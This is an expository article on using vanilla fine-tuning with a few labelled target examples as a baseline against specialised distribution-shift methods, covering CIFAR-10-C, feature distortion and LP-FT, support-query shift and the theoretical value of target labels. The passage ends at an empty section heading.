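# Fine-tuning on a few labelled target examples as the baseline for distribution-shift methods

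## The problem, the data and the baseline

Fine-tuning on a few labelled target examples adapts a trained machine-learning model to data unlike its training data. Someone collects and labels a small number of the new examples, then continues ordinary training on them. Practitioners use this method on real tasks, and researchers also use it as a simple baseline that a more elaborate method should beat before anyone has a reason to prefer it.

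Classifiers often need to be adapted to new settings. A medical image classifier can lose accuracy at a hospital whose devices and image processing differ from those used for its training data, and a satellite image classifier can do worse in a region where buildings are shaped and spaced differently. Many methods are meant to reduce such losses. Some need no data from the new setting, some need unlabelled examples from it, and some need labelled examples.

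### A running example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on the 50,000 clean images and adapted it with 1,000 labelled corrupted images, using the most severe level of each of 14 corruptions. Averaged over the corruptions, the network classified 52.6% of corrupted images correctly before adaptation and 79.9% after further training of all its parameters on the 1,000 images.

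The clean photographs represent the *source distribution*, the data on which a model first trains. The corrupted photographs represent the *target distribution*, the data on which the model must perform. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*, whether it lies in the inputs, the mix of subgroups or the way labels depend on inputs. The 1,000 labelled corrupted images are the *support set*, the few labelled target examples available for adaptation. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on other corrupted images, the *query set*. The two sets must not overlap, because a network can memorise the 1,000 support images and still do badly on new ones.

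A task's *way* is its number of classes, and its *shot* is the number of labelled examples per class. The running example is therefore ten-way and, if the classes are equally represented, 100-shot. That is far more examples per class than is usual in few-shot learning, which studies learning from a handful of examples. The usual benchmarks in that field are five-way with one or five shots, and researchers average results over hundreds of randomly drawn tasks, called episodes, each with its own classes, support set and query set. Lee and colleagues also tried smaller support sets on the corrupted images, down to one image per class.

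In the running example, the ten classes stay the same and only the pictures change. Most few-shot benchmarks also introduce new target classes, so a network trained to tell dogs from pianos might then have to distinguish two kinds of beetle. Results from one setting do not necessarily hold in the other.

### Vanilla fine-tuning

Write $\theta$ for all the parameters of the network and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ when it receives input $x$. Source training has already produced the parameters $\theta_{\text{src}}$. The support set holds $n$ labelled pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, with $n = 1{,}000$ in the running example. Vanilla fine-tuning starts from the source parameters and minimises the average loss on the support set:

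$$\theta_0 = \theta_{\text{src}}, \qquad \min_{\theta} \; L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss on one example is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. In its simplest form, each training step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch $B$ of support examples,

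$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta_t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Neither formula includes source data, so the network retains its earlier training only through the starting point, $\theta_{\text{src}}$. A modern network has so many parameters that many different settings would fit the 1,000 images in the support set perfectly, and a good number of those settings would misclassify almost any new image. Starting at $\theta_{\text{src}}$, taking small steps and stopping early all make training more likely to end close to the setting that already worked on the source data.

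As a procedure, the method is short:

1. Load the source parameters. If the target classes are new, give the network a new final layer for them; otherwise keep the old one.
2. Take a batch of support examples, compute the average loss and update every parameter.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the support set. Lee and colleagues made 15 passes on CIFAR-10-C.
4. Keep the version of the network that did best on some held-out labelled target examples, and measure its accuracy on the query set.

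Lee and colleagues used held-out target labels to decide when to stop training and to choose among three learning rates (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001). Collecting these labels takes as much work as collecting training labels. A method's *label budget* therefore includes every labelled target example it uses, whether for training, early stopping or choosing settings.

"Vanilla" fine-tuning adds no term to the loss and no module to the network, and it freezes no parameters. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step, is a borderline case. Lee and colleagues used it, but it is so common in ordinary training that few people would count it as an addition. The name also leaves many choices open, including the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) argues that the widely used optimizer Adam causes failures of full fine-tuning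 on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A *specialised method* is any method designed for few-shot learning or distribution shift that someone compares with vanilla fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of shift

Lee and colleagues sort shifts by the stage of processing at which source and target part ways.

An *input-level* shift changes the raw input but not its meaning. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images are the clearest example. A blurred ship is still a ship, but the network has difficulty with it because the pixels have changed.

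In a *feature-level* shift, the source and target data have the same classes, but each class contains different subtypes. In Entity-30, a benchmark of 30 broad categories, the source images for the class "vegetables" show some kinds of vegetable and the target images show others. The image quality doesn't change, but the network must recognise new shapes and colours as belonging to the same class.

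An *output-level* shift changes the relation between what the network detects and the right answer. Lee and colleagues built an extreme version by renumbering the CIFAR-10 labels, so that class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8 and so on. The images were identical to those in the source data, but the unadapted network scored 0%.

A more realistic output-level case is Waterbirds, an image dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the source data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. In the target data, the four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The correct label for each picture has not changed, but the background no longer predicts it. On data like these, average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a subgroup, so researchers often report *worst-group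 accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, for instance waterbirds on land.

Real shifts seldom fit one kind exactly. Lee and colleagues describe the differences between hospitals in a set of tissue images as closer to an input-level shift, because the lighting varies, and the differences between world regions in satellite images as closer to a feature-level shift. Work on clinical prediction often uses broader categories. In *AutoAdapt*, a system for moving models between hospitals, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separate a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, from a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, $P(y \mid x)$. New sensors or a different patient population change $P(x)$. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ arises, for example, when a model that learned to predict one outcome must now predict another only partly related to it.

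### What data each family of methods uses

Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret without knowing what data each method was allowed to use. *Domain generalization* is the hardest setting for the model, which trains only on source data, usually from several domains, and must then work on a target it has never seen. It is also the easiest for the person deploying the model, who doesn't have to collect any target data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes this setting from related ones and tests nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training on the pooled source data matched or beat the best published results, an early sign that simple baselines in this area deserved more care than they had received.

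*Unsupervised adaptation* uses target inputs but no target labels. Some versions train jointly on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Others, such as *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), need only the trained model and the incoming target inputs. *Tent* adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of its parameters, to make its predictions on each batch more confident.

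This can work very well on corrupted images. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found that Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity from 56.5% to 81.4% without target labels. This is close to the 79.9% in the running example, but the two figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the sets of corruptions differ and Tent was tested on the same 10,000 images per condition that it had adapted on. Confidence is an unreliable guide when the source model is mostly wrong. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues moved a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent increased its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

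*Meta-learning* also uses a labelled support set, but prepares for it during source training. The model trains on thousands of small practice tasks, each with its own support and query sets, to get better at solving such tasks. Prototypical networks (ProtoNet) learn features in which a new example lies near the average of its class. MAML learns starting parameters from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. The practice tasks come from source data, so these methods need access to that data and some control over the original model's training.

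Like vanilla fine-tuning, the remaining families start from a finished source model and a support set. They differ only in which parameters they train. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) trains a small number of added or selected parameters and freezes the rest. The best-known example, LoRA, learns a compact correction to the network's large weight matrices. *Last-layer retraining*, also called linear probing, freezes the network and fits a new final linear layer. Because these methods all need the same data, experimenters can compare them fairly. In the main hospital experiments of *AutoAdapt*, for example, LoRA, full fine-tuning and a new head on a frozen network all received the same 64 labelled patients.

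| Family | Source data needed | Unlabelled target inputs | Labelled target examples | What changes on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled, usually from several domains | No | No | Nothing |
| Unsupervised adaptation | Labelled for joint training; none for methods such as Tent | Yes | No | Depends on the method; normalisation layers in Tent |
| Meta-learning | Labelled, divided into practice tasks | Usually no | Support set | Class averages (ProtoNet) or parameters (MAML) |
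| PEFT | None beyond the source model | No | Support set | A small set of added or selected parameters |
| Last-layer retraining | None beyond the source model | No | Support set | A new final linear layer |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | None beyond the source model | No | Support set | All parameters |

### How the baseline gained standing

In the late 2010s, much of the research on few-shot image classification focused on meta-learning, and papers tended to include plain transfer from a source model only as a weak baseline. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reimplemented several leading methods under common conditions. They found that the baseline was weak partly because earlier implementations had trained it without the usual data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours training images. With augmentation, its five-shot accuracy on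 mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of 100 everyday object classes, rose from 54.5% to 62.5%, less than two points behind ProtoNet.

Chen and colleagues then made the shift larger, training on mini-ImageNet and testing on species of birds. Here the baseline reached 65.6%, against 62.0% for ProtoNet and 51.3% for MAML. They attributed this to the practice tasks, which all came from the source dataset and so gave the meta-learners no experience of adapting to very different data. MAML was also designed to stop after a few updates, and it improved markedly when they let it continue for 100. However, their baseline retrained only the last layer, so the experiment is evidence for simple transfer in general more than for updating every parameter. Tian, Wang and colleagues later reported a similar result in *Rethinking Few-shot Image Classification*, where a linear classifier on a fixed network outperformed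 the leading few-shot methods of the time.

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained all the network's parameters. With five labelled examples per class on mini-ImageNet, their fine-tuned network scored 78.2%, close to the 78.6% of MetaOpt SVM, a strong meta-learner. With one example per class, it scored 57.7% against MetaOpt SVM's 62.6%. The networks differed in architecture, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. The paper is better known for a variant called transductive fine-tuning, which beat the existing methods even with one example per class, scoring 65.7%. This variant also trains on the unlabelled query images, pushing the network towards confident predictions on them. Because it uses more data than vanilla fine-tuning, its score should not be credited to the simpler method.

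In 2020, *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, by Guo, Codella and colleagues, tested much larger shifts than the one to bird photographs, which still show natural objects. It adapted networks trained on mini-ImageNet to images of diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Averaged over the four datasets and over support sets of 5, 20 and 50 shots, fine-tuning all layers reached 67.2% and retraining only the last layer 67.4%, which is well within the margin of error. The best meta-learner, ProtoNet, reached 59.8%. (The abstract reports a 12.8% deficit for meta-learning, which matches the relative gap between last-layer retraining and ProtoNet; the absolute gap is 7.6 percentage points.) One meta-learner, MatchingNet, did worse on average than a classifier on top of a network with random weights.

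These results changed what counted as a serious comparison, and later studies such as *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) revisited the question. In these results, though, a few labels were not enough for every shift. On the chest X-rays, the images least like the source data, full fine-tuning with five examples per class reached 26.0% accuracy on a five-way task, where guessing would give 20%.

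## Adapting to the new data versus staying robust on unseen data

Much of the evidence behind fine-tuning's reputation for fragility under distribution shift comes from experiments in which the model received no labels from the test distribution. In the running example, by contrast, the 1,000 labelled support images came from the same corrupted data as the query images.

Part of the confusion arises because people use "fine-tuning" for two different stages of training. Many networks first learn general features from a very large collection of data, which is *pretraining*. "Fine-tuning" can mean the next stage, training on labelled source data for the task, or a possible final stage, training on a small support set from the target.

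In an *adaptation* experiment, researchers fine-tune on labelled target examples and test on other examples from the same target. In a *robustness* experiment, they fine-tune on the source, without any labelled target examples, and test on the target. Lee and colleagues ran adaptation experiments. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant robustness experiments and shares some datasets with Lee and colleagues' paper. One is Living-17, a benchmark of 17 animal categories. In its bear category, the source contains black bears and sloth bears, and the target contains brown bears and polar bears.

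| Accuracy on the target (%) | Kumar and colleagues: fine-tuned on source only | Lee and colleagues: before target labels | Lee and colleagues: after fine-tuning on target labels | Target labels in the support set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 (animals) | 77.8 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 850 |
| Entity-30 (broad categories) | 60.7 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 1,500 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.0 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 62 |

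The two papers use different networks and different regions in the satellite data, so the only controlled comparison is between the "before" and "after" columns. In that comparison, fine-tuning on target labels helped every time, though only slightly on the satellite images, where the support set had one image per class. Lee and colleagues also adapted a tumour classifier to a new hospital with 100 labelled images, which raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 92.3%.

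The same distinction matters when researchers compare fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts the labelled examples in a language model's prompt. It also matters when they test reward models, which predict human preferences, on unseen preference data.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, or *head*. They explained the difference between the two methods with a simplified linear network. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and the head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top B x$. Pretraining has already made $B$ good, but $v$ starts at random or at zero.

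With squared error on a training example $(x, y)$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B \,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top.$$

The trouble develops in three steps:

1. A random head gives wrong predictions, so the error in brackets is large. Training responds by changing the features as well as the head, although the features were not at fault.
2. Every update to $B$ is a multiple of $x^\top$. If an input direction $u$ is at right angles to all the training inputs, then $x^\top u = 0$ and its features $Bu$ never change.
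3. The head and the changed features settle on values that work together on the training inputs. Inputs in other directions still have their old features, which the new head doesn't fit.

A numerical example with two inputs and one feature illustrates the effect. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has found exactly this feature. The feature is then $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the head multiplies it by $v$, so the correct head is $v = 1$. However, $x_2 = 0$ in all the fine-tuning data.

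Linear probing can change only $v$, so it finds $v = 1$ and predicts correctly on every input. Full fine-tuning fits the training data whenever $v b_1 = 1$. If the head starts at zero and the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of $-1$, and training ends with a perfect fit at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. But $b_2$ is still 1, so for the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ the network predicts 0.79 when the answer is 1.

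Stopping early doesn't help here, because $v$ rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches the correct value. A lower learning rate doesn't help either, since the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Starting with a good head does help, because if $v$ starts at 1, the training error is zero and the weights don't change.

Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that, in a linear setting, fine-tuning has some target error throughout training, and that the guaranteed minimum error grows with the distance between the initial head and the correct one. The result requires good pretrained features and target inputs that lie partly outside the directions covered by the training data. Fine-tuning does better than linear probing on the source data because it can correct small faults in the features, which linear probing leaves unchanged.

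### Evidence from ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten shifts, including changes of animal subtype, drawing style and world region. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so these were not few-shot experiments, and Kumar and colleagues used the target data only for evaluation. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on source test data and 59.3% on target data, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%.

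The largest gap was on DomainNet, where a network trained on sketches was tested on recognising the same objects in photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. This dataset accounts for about a third of the average difference, but linear probing also scored higher on seven of the other nine datasets.

The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are close copies of their source datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored higher, at 92.3% to 82.7%. It also scored higher on the Living-17 target, at 71% to 66%, when the pretrained network was weaker. The theory applies when the features are good and the shift is large, so both results are consistent with it.

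Other checks support the proposed mechanism, with some reservations. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by target accuracy, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images further than those of target images, but only slightly (0.0188 against 0.0167). Real target images share many directions with the source images, so the clean separation in the linear model is at best an approximation.

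Fine-tuning also looks less fragile when compared with training from scratch. On Living-17, a network with no pretraining scored 58.2% on the target, about 20 points below the fine-tuned one, according to slides on the same work by Liang, Ma and colleagues.

The remedy, *LP-FT*, fits the head first by training a linear probe on the frozen network, then fine-tunes the whole network from there. It takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over the same datasets, it reached 85.7% on the source and 68.9% on the targets, better than either method alone. It moved the features of the Living-17 images less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. On the source satellite images, however, it scored 51.8%, against 56.5% for fine-tuning.

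Newer results show a similar trade-off. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), vanilla fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, raised accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% on ImageNet and from 61.9% to 70.6% on the near-copy ImageNetV2. But accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects.

Feature distortion should matter less for adaptation in the running example, because the network keeps its trained head instead of starting with the random one that causes the distortion. Where new classes require a new head, fitting it before fine-tuning the whole network is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

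A support set of ten images cannot cover all the directions in which images from the same target vary, so some query images will resemble the neglected inputs in the linear model. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier transfer experiments in which linear probing could beat fine-tuning when there were very few examples per class, but fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 per class. Lee and colleagues later used the same kind of analysis to construct a shift on which full fine-tuning with too few target examples always leaves some error, even though it starts from a trained head. Training only the first layer removes this error.

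### A radar study that mixes the two

Some experiments combine source fine-tuning with target labels, and their results are easy to misread. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv3-S, a small vision network pretrained on natural images without labels, to recognise human activities by radar. A moving body changes the frequency of the reflected signal, and a plot of these changes over time can serve as an image.

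They trained all the network's parameters on source radar data, trained only about 3% of them (PEFT), or left the network unchanged. They then froze it and fitted a linear layer on ten labelled target examples per class. The people in this support set never appeared in the test set.

| Shift | All parameters trained on source | PEFT on source | No source training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 82.1% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
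| New direction of movement | 81.4% | 83.6% | 38.2% |
| New dataset | 30.9% | 66.9% | 63.9% |

Full fine-tuning did best under the mildest shift, where the radar and recording protocol stayed the same but the source participants were 21 to 44 years old and the target participants 45 to 98. In the new dataset, the radar, its frequency, the signal processing, the surroundings and the people all differed. On that dataset, full fine-tuning on the source cut accuracy from 63.9% to 30.9%, barely above the 29.4% from always guessing the most common activity.

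This is strong evidence that source training can destroy useful features. The drop is far larger than the variation between training runs, and a second fully fine-tuned network, ResNet50, did almost as badly, at 33.1%. But the target labels could change only the last layer, so this does not test vanilla fine-tuning on the support set. Chelouche and colleagues did not report results from further training the whole network on the same 50 target examples, so we don't know whether that would have reversed the damage.

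The target labels helped even in this limited role. On the new direction of movement, the best method reached 47.2% without them and 83.6% with them. On the new dataset, no method without target labels did better than always guessing the most common activity.

### Robustness with fewer source labels

Kumar and colleagues had at least 20,000 training images, which leaves open whether their remedy works with less data. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, using ImageNet, wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam) and tissue images from several hospitals (Camelyon). "Low-shot" here means roughly 1,000 to 30,000 source images. On ImageNet that could be one image per class, but Camelyon has only two classes, so even its smallest set held 1,500 images per class. They used the target data only for testing,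 so this is a robustness benchmark.

Singh and colleagues required a method to pass two tests before they counted it as an improvement. It had to raise target accuracy above that of a reference model. It also had to do better on the target than its source accuracy would predict,

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{target}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) > 0,$$

where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the source and target accuracies of standard models. The purpose of this second condition is to separate robustness from general improvement. The curve fitted well on ImageNet and iWildCam but poorly on Camelyon, where it explained only half of the variation, so the simple change in target accuracy is more reliable there.

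No pretrained network was best on all three datasets. CLIP can classify images from class names alone, and it averaged 57.4% accuracy this way on the shifted versions of ImageNet. A classifier fitted to CLIP's features on the few training images averaged only 27.5%. On Camelyon, a two-way task, the fitted classifier did better, scoring 77.3%, while CLIP without training scored 51.6%, close to chance.

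Head-first fine-tuning (LP-FT) was unreliable too. With a network called MSN and the full Camelyon training set of about 300,000 images, it raised target accuracy by 7.5 points over linear probing, which trains only a classifier on frozen features. With 15,000 images it brought no gain. On iWildCam it often failed to beat linear probing even with all the data. These results don't contradict those of Kumar and colleagues, because they don't show how LP-FT compares with full fine-tuning from a random head.

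WiSE-FT applied to CLIP was the only method that helped on every dataset and at every size. WiSE-FT averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. On Camelyon, though, Singh and colleagues set the mixing weight to 1, which in the usual notation keeps only the fine-tuned weights. If they followed that notation, the method that succeeded on Camelyon was ordinary fine-tuning from the head CLIP builds out of class names, which is another way to start with a sensible head.

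### When the support and query sets differ

Adaptation and robustness can overlap in practice, because a user's labelled target examples may come from slightly different conditions than the data the model will be used on. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, named this problem *support-query shift* and built a testbed for it. In two of its three datasets, the support images (the labelled examples) have one kind of corruption and the query images (those to be classified) have another, for example noise in one set and altered contrast in the other. Both the classes and the corruptions are new to the network.

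The paper's own method did best in most of the tests. With five labelled images per class, it scored 49.7% on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 59.9% on corrupted mini-ImageNet. When the support and query sets had the same corruption, it scored 88.5% on CIFAR-100 and 75.2% on mini-ImageNet. The 88.5% score is surprisingly high for a small four-layer network, so the gap of about 15 points on mini-ImageNet is more reliable.

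More labels did not make up for the mismatch. On mini-ImageNet, one matched image per class gave 64.3%, better than five mismatched images per class. A shift between real people's handwriting did less harm. The method scored 93.6% with one labelled character per class from one writer and queries from another, compared with 99.7% without the shift.

The testbed did not include vanilla fine-tuning. The nearest method was transductive fine-tuning, which also trains on the unlabelled queries. It scored lower than ProtoNet on CIFAR-100 with five shots (37.3% versus 42.8%) but higher on mini-ImageNet (51.3% versus 47.6%). Neither method has a clear advantage under this kind of shift.

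Bennequin and colleagues describe two solutions, which are to collect a new support set as the data change, which requires human labour, or to align the support and query sets using unlabelled queries. Their method matches support examples with nearby queries in feature space, moves each support example to a weighted average of its matches, and then computes class averages as ProtoNet does. This can work only if the nearby queries usually belong to the same class as the support example. *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning* (2023) also aligns the two sets in feature space.

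Recent experiments can still omit differences between the labelled target examples and the unseen data. Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, tested few-shot classifiers on satellite images with increasingly severe changes of brightness, contrast and noise. They applied the same corruption to the support and query images, so their results describe adaptation to corrupted images, not robustness to a mismatch between the two sets.

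### Support sets that are old or come from one site

Suppose a hospital labels 100 scans in March, fine-tunes a model on 80 and tests it on the other 20. The test accuracy measures how well the model has adapted to that hospital's March scans. Robustness is how well it performs on scans from other conditions, such as those taken in June or at a second hospital. *Drift Happens* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy on held-out data from the same period may not last on future inputs.

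How quickly a model's performance declines as its data ages depends heavily on the field. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a recommendation model retained 97% of its initial performance after a week, 92% to 94% after a month and 63% to 73% after three years. For this kind of data, a support set from last month is slightly out of date. Satellite images seem to change more slowly. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) found that most models took about six years to drift past a set threshold.

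Clinical data suggest that a support set from a single period carries an extra risk. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared models trained on records from one hospital system and tested on later records from another, Duke. The model trained on only one year of data lost the most in the short term, 11.5% after two years, compared with a newly trained model tested on Duke data from the same year. Another model, TransGLM, lost 5.7%. None of these studies of change over time used a handful of labelled examples, so they are better evidence that the risk exists than of its size for a small support set.

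A sensible response is to label examples from several dates or sites where possible, and to hold out the most recent ones, or those from a separate site, for testing. If there is only one batch, splitting it by patient, device or day gives a stricter test than splitting it at random, because near-duplicates cannot end up in both the training and test sets.

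## Why a few target labels are worth so much

Unlabelled target data show which inputs a model will receive, but not their correct labels. A method can sometimes adapt without target labels, because the source data and the new inputs together determine the correct ones. When they don't, more unlabelled data can't help, but a few target labels can make a very large difference.

### Two targets with the same inputs

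The argument runs as follows:

1. Two possible targets, A and B, can have exactly the same inputs but different correct labels.
2. A method without target labels receives the same data in both cases, namely the labelled source data and the target inputs. It therefore produces the same classifier for A as for B.
3. Where A and B give an input different labels, that classifier can be right for at most one of them. If there are many such inputs, it must do badly on at least one target.
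4. A labelled example of such an input rules out A or B.

If $\delta$ is the fraction of inputs on which the labels differ, any classifier $f$ satisfies

$$\text{acc}_A(f) + \text{acc}_B(f) \le 2 - \delta.$$

When targets A and B give an input different labels, a single prediction can be correct for at most one of them. If they disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs, a model that makes the same predictions for both targets therefore has an accuracy of at most $1 - \delta/2$ on one of them. This limit is 90% if they disagree on a fifth of the inputs and 50% if they disagree on all of them.

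For example, suppose that in an extreme version of Waterbirds, every waterbird in the source appears on water and every landbird on land. The rules "name the bird" and "name the background" then fit the source equally well. One labelled photograph of a waterbird on land is enough to show which rule the user wants, whereas unlabelled photographs of birds on mixed backgrounds are not.

Without target labels, the user may not notice the failure. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the user's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(y \mid x)$. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for both *covariate shift*, where $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not, and *label shift*, where the class frequencies $P(y)$ change and $P(x \mid y)$ does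 not.

In an invented example, half of the source population is ill, and 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have a cough. In the target population, 74% have a cough. Under covariate shift, a person without a cough is ill with probability 20%, as in the source. Under label shift, 90% of the target population must be ill, and a person without a cough is ill with probability 69%. The best prediction for that person is therefore "healthy" under covariate shift and "ill" under label shift, although the unlabelled data are identical. Testing ten people without a cough in the target population would usually show which shift occurred. About two should be ill under covariate shift and about seven under label shift, and choosing label shift when five or more are ill is wrong at most about 5% of the time.

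### The reversed labels of CIFAR-Flip

In CIFAR-Flip, the renumbered version of CIFAR-10, an image with label $y$ in the source has label $9 - y$ in the target. The two labels always differ because 9 is odd, so any prediction that is correct under the old labels is wrong under the new ones. A model that is 95% accurate on the source can therefore score at most 5% on the target, and only if every mistake matches the new label, which would require confusing particular pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and trucks. Lee and colleagues measured 0%, which is consistent with this limit.

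The source and target images are the same, so comparing them reveals nothing. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for models whose data shift over time, points out that flipping the labels of equally common classes also leaves the class frequencies $P(y)$ unchanged, so this is not label shift. A method that looks for changes in the inputs or the class frequencies has nothing to correct.

The theory of domain adaptation describes the same difficulty with a quantity called the *ideal joint error*, the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier $h$ can reach:

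$$\lambda = \min_h \big[\text{err}_{\text{source}}(h) + \text{err}_{\text{target}}(h)\big].$$

According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), adaptation requires a small $\lambda$ as well as a close match between the source and target inputs. In CIFAR-Flip the inputs match perfectly, but $\lambda$ is at least 1, because no classifier can give an image both of its labels. Measuring $\lambda$ requires target labels, so a user without any can't rule out a large $\lambda$.

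A few labels solve the problem if the user knows that the classes have only changed their numbers. The user runs the old model on a labelled target image and notes which old class it predicts. If the model predicts "ship", old class 8, for an image with the new label 1, then 1 now means ship. One image per class is enough to recover the whole renumbering, out of 3,628,800 possible ones, provided that the old model is right about all ten images. For a model with 95% accuracy, the probability of this is

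$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With three images per class, the user can take a majority vote. The vote is right for one class if at least two of the three predictions are right, which has probability $0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.993$. The probability that the vote is right for all ten classes is $0.993^{10} \approx 0.93$.

Both figures assume that the model's errors on different images are independent and that it is equally accurate on every class. A real model does worse on some classes than on others, which slightly lowers the chance of getting all ten right. But a single error is easy to notice because it assigns two new labels to one old class and none to another, so the user knows that at least one more label is needed.

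This calculation measures the information in the labels, not how well gradient descent uses it. Reversing the order of the ten sets of weights in the final layer would turn every old label into the new one, but full fine-tuning also updates all the other layers, whose features needed no change. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning reached 85.9%, while training only the best-suited part of the network reached 93.8%.

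The calculation also depends on knowing what kind of change took place. If each image had received a new label at random, labelling ten images would give no information about the labels of the others. Labels can therefore replace only some assumptions about the shift.

### When labels add less

The argument fails at its first step if the correct label for an input can't change, which is roughly the case in a pure input-level shift such as image corruption. The source data may then contain all the necessary information, as long as they cover the target inputs.

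The value of target labels depends on how well the source data cover the inputs typical of the target, and a label is worth most in a region with few source examples. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) analysed classification under covariate shift using a number they call the transfer exponent. Roughly, it measures how quickly source examples thin out around typical target inputs. Depending on its value, target labels may help little or improve classification dramatically.

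Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions about the source and target distributions are necessary when a learner has labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives one set of assumptions under which the labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs uniquely determine the target distribution. Every class must occur in the target, no class's source input distribution may be a weighted combination of the other classes' distributions, and the function relating source to target must belong to a restricted family.

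Even when learning without target labels is possible in principle, it can take an impractical number of examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number needed can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions. They also found settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, which helps a user who has millions of unlabelled images and no way to label them.

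Adapting to corrupted images without target labels can raise accuracy, but it can also sharply reduce it. Tent's high score on CIFAR-10-C, described earlier, came without target labels. Lee and colleagues tested another label-free method, MEMO, which alters an image in several ways and trains the network to make the same confident prediction for every version. On ten CIFAR-10-C corruptions, MEMO raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.7% when it updated all parameters and reset them after every image. Updating only the first two layers and keeping the updates from image to image raised accuracy to 75.5%. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, updating all parameters and keeping the updates reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%. The network can become increasingly confident in wrong answers, and without labels nothing in the training objective corrects it.

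### How many labels a shift requires

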